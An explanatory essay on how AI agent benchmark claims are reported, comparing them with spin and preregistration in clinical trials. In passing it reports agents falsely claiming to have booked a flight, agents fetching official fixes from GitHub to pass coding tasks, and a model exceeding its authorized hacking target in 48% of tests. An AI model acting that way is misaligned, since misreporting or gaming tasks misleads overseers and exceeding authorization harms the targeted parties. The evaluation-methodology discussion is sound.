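# Reporting Standards for AI Agent Performance Claims

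## What a performance claim about an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. It runs inside software called a scaffold, or harness, which gives the model its prompts, carries out its tool calls, keeps a memory of earlier steps and sets limits on the run. A performance claim is a published statement that an agent reaches some level of capability or safety, usually in comparison with something else. AI developers make such claims in launch posts and in model reports (system cards), which describe a model's tests and results at release. Vendors who build products on other companies' models make them too, as do academic researchers.

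Most claims rest on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, a typical and widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and edits the code. It passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and no other test breaks. The score is the percentage of tasks passed. An accurate score can still mislead because the claim leaves out most of what produced it.

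### The parts of one sentence

A typical launch post might say, "our agent completes 80% of tasks, ahead of its rivals." This invented claim leaves out ten facts that a reader would need to check it. Real posts supply some of these facts in small print. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model of that name, has seventeen footnotes and contains real examples of most of the gaps in the invented claim.

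The phrase "our agent" does not specify the **model version**. One product name can cover several variants, which differ in how long they reason before answering (the "effort" setting) and in their safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests. In OpenAI's comparison table, the scores listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable on two tests come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

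The same two words also cover the **scaffold** and the **tools**. A scaffold's standing instructions can steer the agent's work. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI's message to Astra included an instruction to avoid creating excessive test files. Tools determine what the agent can reach. In some early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) let coding agents use the web. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the project's official fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and Liu and Han discarded those runs.

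An agent needs a **budget** of steps, time and money to "complete" anything, and somebody has to set it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% on a test of writing working attacks on the Chrome browser when limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The **number of attempts** can matter as much. On SRE-Bench, where an agent has to work out a program's logic without seeing its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four.

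A **grader** must also decide whether a run succeeded. The grader may be a suite of automatic tests, a second AI model or a person, and graders can check different evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript, which is the full log of the run, may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

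The "80%" depends on a **metric**, the rule that turns many runs into one number. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task. The same agent has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 51% chance (0.8³) of succeeding all three times. Evaluators call these metrics pass@3 and pass^3. In its launch tables, OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort setting.

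"Of tasks" refers to the **task set**, meaning which tasks were used, how many there were, and who selected them. OpenAI's headline figure for computer use comes from the part of the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark that works without internet access. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page with that model's launch results, one cybersecurity row has a note saying "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks". The scores in that row therefore come from different tests, although they are presented like a ranking.

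A claim that an agent is "ahead of its rivals" needs a **baseline**, which is whatever the agent is compared with. A rival's score may come from the rival's own report, an outside tester, or a run by the company making the claim. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own model GPT-5.4 as the grader.

The sentence doesn't name the **validator**, the party that vouches for the result. For one of Astra's scores, the validator is ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark. For a robotics test in Anthropic's table, it is Anthropic, which notes that it ran the test internally.

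### The score belongs to the model and its scaffold together

Two careful reports can give different scores for the same model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a paper and a blog post whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. One used the benchmark's official scaffold and the other used a custom one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still did not know which score to cite. They thought the choices behind both reports were reasonable, but neither report contained enough information for a reader to decide whether the scores were comparable.

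A language model retains no information between steps on its own. At each step, the scaffold assembles a text from the task, the instructions and the history so far, and the model receives only that text. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the scaffold to the controller in a feedback system because it determines what information the model gets, how errors are reported back to it, and when the run stops.

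The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

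When Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported its results in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, at a cost of about $19,000. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". In ARC Prize's view, the standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

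Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but comparing models is misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that this comparison spread widely and that the site's own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so the mixed comparison exaggerated an improvement that was real and very large.

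How far this case generalises is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when models are of similar strength. One of their main examples is from SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. By comparison, the scores of six leading models in the standard scaffold differed by at most 4.9 points.

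Liu and Han added a control that earlier comparisons lacked by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed. They note that almost all published comparisons rest on single runs, although scores from ten repeats of one unchanged setup can differ by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three scaffolds in everyday use. On 45 hard tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup. No scaffold was consistently best. OpenCode, one of the three, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat one of them by 14 points with another model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller scaffold effect. Across 642 tasks, three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success and the model 2.7%. However, one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text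 that models process) per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Han's scaffolds all either keep the whole conversation history or summarise it when it grows too long, whereas the harness that hampered Sol discarded parts of it. The kind of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely scaffolds agree when ranking the same models and found values from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The difference between two competent coding scaffolds is thus often no bigger than chance, but the difference between a generic scaffold and one that suits the model can account for most of the score. A reader cannot tell which situation applies unless the claim names the scaffold. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026)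 describes comparing agents' scores as "comparing two systems, not two models".

### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim states that an agent can do something useful, and a high score supports it. A safety claim states that an agent cannot do something dangerous, or that it will not misbehave when it could, and a low score usually supports it. OpenAI's post contains both kinds, and its alignment table marks most rows "lower is better". One test in the table gave the model a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether it went beyond its authorized target. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

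The direction of a claim matters because scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better prompts, more tools and extra attempts. A company selling a coding product has a strong incentive to elicit well on a coding benchmark. On a test of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the same company gets a more reassuring result by making less effort.

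*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability and explains why a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have elicited it poorly, or safeguards may have lowered the score. In the last case, the model will look less dangerous than it proves to be once users find a way around the safeguards. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore good evidence that the ability exists, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that, in general, current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

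Developers sometimes test dangerous capabilities thoroughly. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability without its production safeguards and lifted one benchmark's six-hour limit to measure the full extent of that ability. But cybersecurity is unusual because customers want a model that can find the holes in their own systems, so a high score helps sell the product as well as indicating a danger. Developers don't have this commercial reason to test a model's skill at making biological weapons, because that skill has no legitimate buyers.

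### Who relies on these claims

Most readers of a performance claim cannot rerun the test behind it, but many act on the claim anyway. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a model gets credit for what its scaffold did, the error affects decisions about which models to fund and which agents to deploy, so investors are at risk too.

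Regulators depend on evaluations but have not settled what an evaluation is. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) observes that the Act offers little guidance beyond that phrase, which leaves providers to define the evaluations themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments may end up relying on incomplete or selectively reported results.

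Developers use the same results to decide what to release. Many have adopted safety policies that rely heavily on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its own policy. It launched the model with stronger safeguards than its predecessor's and made it refuse advanced work such as writing exploits. If weak elicitation had produced a low score, the case for those restrictions would have been weaker.

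### Terms from clinical trials

Doctors have long been in this position. They cannot repeat a drug trial before writing a prescription, so they have to judge the drug from the published report.

In a **randomised trial**, chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so that the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. (Evaluators of AI agents also use "trial" to mean a single attempt at a task.) The **comparator** is what the other group receives, such as a placebo, an older drug or the usual care, and corresponds to the baseline in an agent claim. The **primary outcome** is the one result, named in advance, that decides how the study came out, for example the number of deaths within a year. A **reporting checklist** sets out what a report must contain so that readers can assess the study. The best-known checklist for randomised trials is CONSORT, which McCaslin and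 colleagues cite as a precedent for their standard.

Randomisation matters less in benchmarks than in drug trials, because two agents can attempt the same tasks from the same starting point. It becomes important when the claim is about people, for example that employees finish their work faster with an agent.

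## Spin in clinical trial reports and its counterparts in agent claims

A trial report can give every number correctly and still leave readers with too high an opinion of the treatment. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, whatever the motive. A critic can therefore point out spin without showing that anybody meant to deceive.

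### Measuring spin

The usual method for identifying spin comes from Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010). *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* examined only trials whose primary outcome showed no statistically significant difference between groups. By convention, a difference is significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Because a trial with a nonsignificant result has not shown that the treatment works, any passage that presents the treatment as beneficial or distracts the reader from that result counts as spin.

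Of 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006, 72 qualified. Two readers appraised each with a standard form. They found spin in 13 titles (18%), in the results section of 27 abstracts (38%) and in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%). In 17 abstracts the conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. Spin was somewhat less common in the main texts, appearing in 21 results sections, 31 discussions and 36 conclusions.

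*"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) gives higher totals for the same 72 reports, with spin in 49 abstracts (68%) and 44 main texts (61%). These totals are compatible with the original summary's figures because they count an abstract or main text once if spin occurs anywhere in it, while the original summary counts each section separately. With 72 reports, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for abstract conclusions, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 46% to 70%.

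### The strategies

Trials measure many outcomes, so authors whose primary outcome disappoints can lead with a **secondary outcome** that went well. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The investigators of one trial had redesigned it midway and could no longer assess its primary outcome, the time until the disease progressed. In their abstract, they led with the 51.7% response rate and called the treatment "encouraging", although the time to progression was only 4.4 months.

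Authors can also stress a **subgroup**. With enough subgroups, one will usually look good by chance. In another myeloma trial, the authors reported a "trend to higher response" in an exploratory subgroup, though even there the difference was not significant. Authors can similarly change which patients they count, for example by analysing only those who followed the treatment as planned. This excludes patients who gave up because the treatment was failing them.

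A **within-group comparison** measures patients against their own condition at the start of the trial. Many patients improve without any treatment, which is why trials have a second group. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) describes a subtler version, in which the treated group improves significantly, the other group does not, and the trial's authors take this as a sign of benefit. But the difference between the groups can be tiny, with one just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it.

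Some researchers treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. In a breast cancer trial with 400 patients, the disease progressed at 0.92 times the comparator's rate in patients on the new drug, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. The investigators concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective" as the comparator. To support such a conclusion, investigators have to state in advance how large a difference would matter and then run a trial large enough to rule it out. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) includes a starker example from a comparison of heart valves, in which researchers described mortality as "statistically similar" when 69.3% of one group and 56.6% of the other were alive after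 20 years.

The boldest strategy is to **recommend the treatment anyway**. This is rare in randomised trials with nonsignificant results. Khan and colleagues found one such recommendation in 93 abstracts and three in the main texts. More often, authors discuss only the treatment's effectiveness and leave readers to infer a recommendation. In non-randomised studies, Lazarus and colleagues found unwarranted advice for practice in 25 of 128 abstracts. One study of 109 patients ended with the advice that "one should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy in difficult cases".

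In all of these, authors also use hopeful wording, such as "a trend toward improvement", for a difference that chance could easily explain, and claim that one thing caused another when the study design can show only that the two occurred together. Causal wording was the most common fault in the non-randomised studies, appearing in 53% of abstracts. In one of these studies, a before-and-after comparison of seven patients, the authors wrote that a hormone "increases" the oxygen in brain tissue.

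### How common it is

Later surveys do not suggest that spin is disappearing. Khan and colleagues studied 93 heart-disease trials published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017, all with nonsignificant primary outcomes, and found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. Most of it was mild. Spin was classed as "high" only when the conclusions did not admit the nonsignificant result, express any doubt, or call for further trials. Only 5 of the 93 abstracts had high spin, compared with a third of abstracts in the 2010 study. This comparison makes the newer trials look slightly better than it should, because the 2010 sample was not confined to leading journals.

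Singstock and colleagues looked for spin in 71 myeloma trials that began enrolment in 2015 or later. They found it in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%), about the rate Boutron and colleagues found in trials from 2006. The overall rate was lower, at 25 of 71 (35%), because the sample included successful trials, and only 9 of the 46 trials with a significant primary outcome had spin (20%).

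All these rates depend on judgement. Khan and colleagues report agreement between their two readers of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the section, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to establish that spin is common, but too low to support fine comparisons between fields or decades.

### Whether spin changes readers' minds

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) tested whether spin changes how clinicians interpret a trial. The researchers took abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and spin in the conclusions, wrote a neutral version of each, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the original abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as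 less rigorous, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but they were still more interested in reading the full article. The effect on perceived benefit is small and could be close to zero. However, these clinicians ran trials, wrote them up or reviewed research grants, so they should be among the hardest readers to mislead.

The difference in ratings was larger among patients and carers. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, showed 900 of them a news story about a drug, either as it had appeared or rewritten without spin. Ratings of the drug's benefit were 1.7 to 2.3 points higher with spin. Part of that gap comes from cautions added to the neutral versions, such as a sentence explaining that few drugs tested on animals ever reach patients. The trials therefore measured the combined effect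 of removing spin and adding a warning.

Spin usually starts with the researchers and spreads to press releases. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared 70 press releases with the articles behind them and found spin in 33 of the releases (47%). Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for articles whose abstracts had spin in their conclusions, but in only 7 of the 42 for articles whose abstracts did not. In a model that also included journal type and trial size, only spin in the abstract predicted spin in the press release. Assessors who read the full articles judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, while separate assessors who read only the press releases judged 79% of them beneficial.

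Many people now get research results through a language model. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the paired abstracts from the 2014 trial and asked them the questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points on average, almost five times the shift among the clinicians, and every model shifted more than the clinicians had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still swayed its ratings more than the clinicians'. Suitable prompts reduced the effect. Many of the 22 models were small, and even the best were far behind those of late 2026, so the size of the shift may differ in current models.

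*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) turned this weakness into a test. OpenAI's o1 model judged whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, first from the conclusions alone and then from the whole abstract. The conclusions alone led it to classify ten unsuccessful trials as successful, which it corrected after reading the whole abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusions omitted the primary outcome. Two others were merely unclear about which treatment was the new one, so a change in the model's answer is a reason to look again rather than proof of spin.

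Spin shifts opinions of a treatment, modestly among experts and more among lay readers, but how many prescriptions or purchases it changes is largely unknown. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review of 35 reports on spin, found only two that examined effects on readers, and only one of those looked at actual decisions.

### Spin in studies of medical AI

*Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented by Yuan and Tan at the Peer Review Congress, surveyed 423 studies from 2023. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusions concentrated on the significant results. In 71%, the main text contained strong statements about the AI's performance, such as "clearly shows". In 24%, the researchers recommended clinical use without testing the system on outside data in the same study.

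Some of these rates are stronger evidence than others. Yuan and Tan give no overall rate of spin, and a strong statement is not spin if the results are strong. They also counted qualifiers such as "might", which many readers would consider ordinary caution. The rate of recommendations made without outside testing is the strongest evidence, because identifying that fault does not require judging tone.

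Earlier work on prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition, supports the same conclusion. To know whether a model works elsewhere, developers need external validation, a test on patients whose data were not used to build the model. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 studies of models built with machine learning. In that review, 21 abstracts included a recommendation to use the model in daily practice, and 20 of those came from studies without any external validation.

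Comparisons between models are also a weak point. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed 62 cancer studies. Researchers had built more than one model in 36 of them, and in 32 of those they compared the models in the discussion. None had named the comparison as an aim or worked out how many patients they would need to detect a difference. One team had planned four models and reported only the "most robust". Dhiman and colleagues could not find a protocol, the written plan of a study, for any of the 62.

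### Counterparts in agent claims

None of these surveys covered AI agents, so the table below draws an analogy and does not show how often each form occurs. The agent claims in it are invented.

| Strategy | In a trial report | In an agent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing a secondary outcome | The abstract opens with the response rate; the time to progression comes later | The post opens with the one benchmark the agent won; the benchmarks where it only tied are in an appendix |
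| Stressing a subgroup | "A trend to higher response" in some patients | "90% on Python tasks", with no figure for the other languages |
| Changing who counts | Only patients who followed the treatment as planned | Only runs that finished, without the crashes, refusals and time-outs |
| Within-group change | Patients improved from where they started | "Twice the score of our last model", with no rival and no simpler agent beside it |
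| Reading "not significant" as "equivalent" | "At least as effective" after an inconclusive trial | "On par with experts" after a few dozen tasks |
| Hopeful wording | "Encouraging", "trend toward" | "Approaching expert level" |
| Causal wording without randomisation | A drug "increases" oxygen in seven patients | "Cut support times by 30%", from teams that chose to adopt the agent |
| Playing down harm | "Well tolerated", although patients had side effects | A success rate with no count of the files deleted or messages sent by mistake |
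| Recommending use anyway | Advice to operate, from an uncontrolled study | "Ready for production", from a benchmark score |

The equivalence error, which treats a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equal performance, is easy to make with agents because benchmarks are often small. Suppose a rival solves 70 of 100 tasks and a new agent solves 66. If the outcomes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rival's lead runs from about −9 to +17 percentage points. The new agent's developer can accurately report "no significant difference", but not that the agent "matches its rival", because the rival may be well ahead. The same error is more dangerous in a safety claim, where "no significant increase in risk" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

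It can also be reasonable to report a subgroup result. OpenAI's offline-only computer-use score for GPT-6 Astra is a subgroup result, and offline tests are easier to repeat because websites change. Whether the score misleads depends on how the agent does on the remaining tasks and whether readers learn that those tasks exist.

### Where the analogy fails

Boutron and colleagues' method for identifying spin requires a primary outcome, which most agent claims lack. A launch post typically contains a table of benchmarks, but the developer has not said before testing which one would decide whether the new agent is better. No single result can therefore count as the failure that the post distracts readers from.

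In medicine, the closest match to agent claims is trials with no clearly specified primary outcome. Lockyer and colleagues found 43 such trials among 132 wound-care trials. They could not apply their full classification to those 43, so they counted claims and results instead. Of the 43 abstracts, 37 included a claim of benefit. The main text included at least one nonsignificant result in 32 of the reports, but only 12 abstracts did. The typical report had nine outcomes in the main text and three in the abstract.

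If a trial measures nine independent outcomes and the treatment does nothing, the probability of at least one "significant" difference at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. For a benchmark table with twenty rows, the probability is about 64%. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these figures, but a developer who can choose the headline result after seeing the table still has an advantage that the reader cannot measure.

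*SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024), a framework for judging spin in studies of prediction models, distinguishes "spin practices" from "facilitators of spin". A spin practice is a mismatch that a reader can confirm from the paper, such as a recommendation for routine use when nobody has validated the model. A facilitator of spin is an omission that forces the reader to guess. Selective reporting counts as a facilitator because nobody can confirm it without a protocol or registration to compare the paper with, and studies of prediction models seldom have either. Developers often build many models and publish the best one, so a reader cannot know how the others performed.

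By that standard, many problems with agent claims are facilitators of spin. If a developer leaves out the budget or doesn't name the scaffold, no one can check whether the claim is exaggerated. Calling an agent "ready for production" based only on a benchmark is itself a spin practice, and a reader can object to it without any information beyond the post.

In medicine, the press release and the article are separate, so Yavchitz and colleagues could compare them. An agent's launch post is often both the announcement and the main source of results, and where no fuller report exists, readers have nothing to compare it with. Regulators don't usually require the missing evidence either. Lockyer and colleagues chose wound care partly because most of its treatments are devices, which manufacturers could sell in Europe without data on effectiveness. Most agent vendors can also sell their products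 without such data.

The last difference is that developers replace models within months. A drug is the same substance ten years after its trial, so a survey of spin published years later can still help doctors who prescribe it. Windisch's study came out in 2026, and the newest of its three models dates from December 2024. A critic who takes that long to show that a launch post was misleading will be correcting a claim about a product that most customers have stopped using, so the information needed to judge an agent claim has to come out with the claim.

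## Stating the claim and registering it before the test

Before testing starts, a developer can write the claim as a sentence that a result could refute, such as "Version 2.1 of our agent solves more of these 400 tasks than version 5 of our rival's when each gets one attempt and $5 per task." A claim like "Our agent is a leap forward for software teams" is too vague for any score to refute.

The developer then names one primary outcome, here the difference between the two success rates, and states which results would make the claim fail. One possible rule is that the claim stands only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the lead lies above zero. The developer can still report cost, speed and other results in the post as secondary outcomes.

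The last step is preregistration. Before the results are known, the developer deposits the claim and the plan in a dated record that nobody can alter. Researchers often use public websites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. Without such a record, a reader cannot tell whether the developer set the pass mark before or after seeing the score, and often can find no pass mark at all. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML, a registration tool, read all 29 of the sandbox's published case studies from 2025 and 2026 but could recover the decision rule from only three, according to a funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site.

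### What the record must fix

Any choice that the record leaves open is one the developer can make after seeing the results.

| Item | What the developer writes down | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, scaffold, tools, prompts and effort setting | Trying several setups and reporting the best |
| Tasks | The task list, or the rule for drawing it, and the grounds for excluding a task or run | Discarding tasks as "broken" once the agent has failed them |
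| Attempts | Attempts and budget per task, and how crashes, refusals and time-outs count | Rerunning only the failures |
| Metric | The formula for the score, and the grader's version and instructions | Switching from pass^3 to pass@3 |
| Baseline | The rival's version, its budget and who runs it | Picking the rival that did worst |
| Analysis | The statistical test and the result that would refute the claim | Moving to a subgroup, or lowering the bar |
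| Stopping | The number of runs, or a rule for ending early | Ending the test while the agent is ahead |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. If two agents are equally good, and the developer checks for a significant difference after each fifth of the tasks and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to register prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can change how a model behaves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, includes the criteria for selecting tasks. Tests for harmful behaviour also need to state the categories of harm, the rate of harm the test should be able to detect, and the decision criteria, all fixed before anyone decides on deployment (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,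 2026).

Developers will have run many tests before they register anything, and Vaccaro's template has a field for that history, including how many prompts and models they tried. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, shows one way to separate this earlier testing from the formal test. The researchers treated every case they had already examined as diagnostic only. They then fixed a formal dataset, the scoring and the stopping criteria, capped the number of changes they could make to the system, and kept all failed attempts. Once they had revealed the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and present the new score as independent evidence.

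### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Before publication, the investigators of all 25 later trials had registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, where they had to declare their outcomes. None of the earlier investigators had done so.

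Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose a main outcome afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

That makes outcome switching a plausible explanation for the fall. But because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the effect of registration cannot be separated from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could test some other explanations, such as tougher comparators, and found that placebos were about equally common in both periods (60% and 64% of trials). They state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

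Another weakness is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication. In their table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many were probably under way before anyone could register them.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids confusing the effect of registration with other changes over time. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had favourable findings, against 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But 35 trials is a small group, and researchers who skip registration may be less careful in other ways. In *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered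 ones to favour the drug. Registration may well reduce false successes, but the fall from 57% to 8% is probably a poor estimate of how many it prevents.

### What happens when somebody checks

A registry entry does little good unless somebody compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting checklist that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and declare any changes.

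Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). Authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The 87% includes minor departures, because measuring the same thing at a new time point counts as a new outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious fault.

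The team wrote a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. But each comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours, and lack of space is a weak excuse when the reports included unplanned outcomes. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT allows authors to change their outcomes as long as they report the change.

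In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies of 20 trial teams. Some teams defended their reports by citing a protocol the public could not see. In one case, the investigators had filed different outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February and July 2015, and neither set matched their June protocol. A developer with several private planning documents could defend almost any result in the same way, so an agent claim needs a single record with a visible history of changes.

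Authors can also still spin the results of a registered trial. Won, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, studied 322 acupuncture trials published from 2013 to 2017. They could compare registered and published primary outcomes in 64 of them. The outcomes differed in 25, and in 15 of those the change favoured a significant result. Among trials with a non-significant primary outcome, they found spin in the abstract's conclusions for 27 of 52 registered trials (52%) and 17 of 26 unregistered ones (65%).

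That difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.335), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +36 percentage points, so registration may still reduce spin. The firmer finding is that about half of the registered trials with disappointing results still had spin. However, registration let Won and colleagues detect the 25 changed outcomes.

### Proposals for AI evaluation

AI research has adopted little of this so far. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI publication venues do not require authors to preregister experiments. Several researchers have now worked out what preregistering AI experiments would involve.

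*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a general procedure in six phases. Evaluators first state the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success. Second, they choose and justify their methods and specify the analysis. Third, they write a project plan and deposit everything so far in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. Fourth, they collect the data, beginning with pilot runs, and fifth, they analyze it. Finally, they draw their conclusions and complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They may return to an earlier phase at any point, because the original version stays on file for comparison.

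Carro and colleagues apply the procedure to six cases, including a customer service agent. Five reconstruct existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the cases illustrate how to fill in the plan but cannot show that registering it changes what evaluators report.

Vaccaro's proposal concerns behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants, for example in economic games. Each new version of such an experiment takes seconds to run and costs pennies, so a researcher can run many and publish one. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question and the handling of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree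 and present their agreement as a robustness check.

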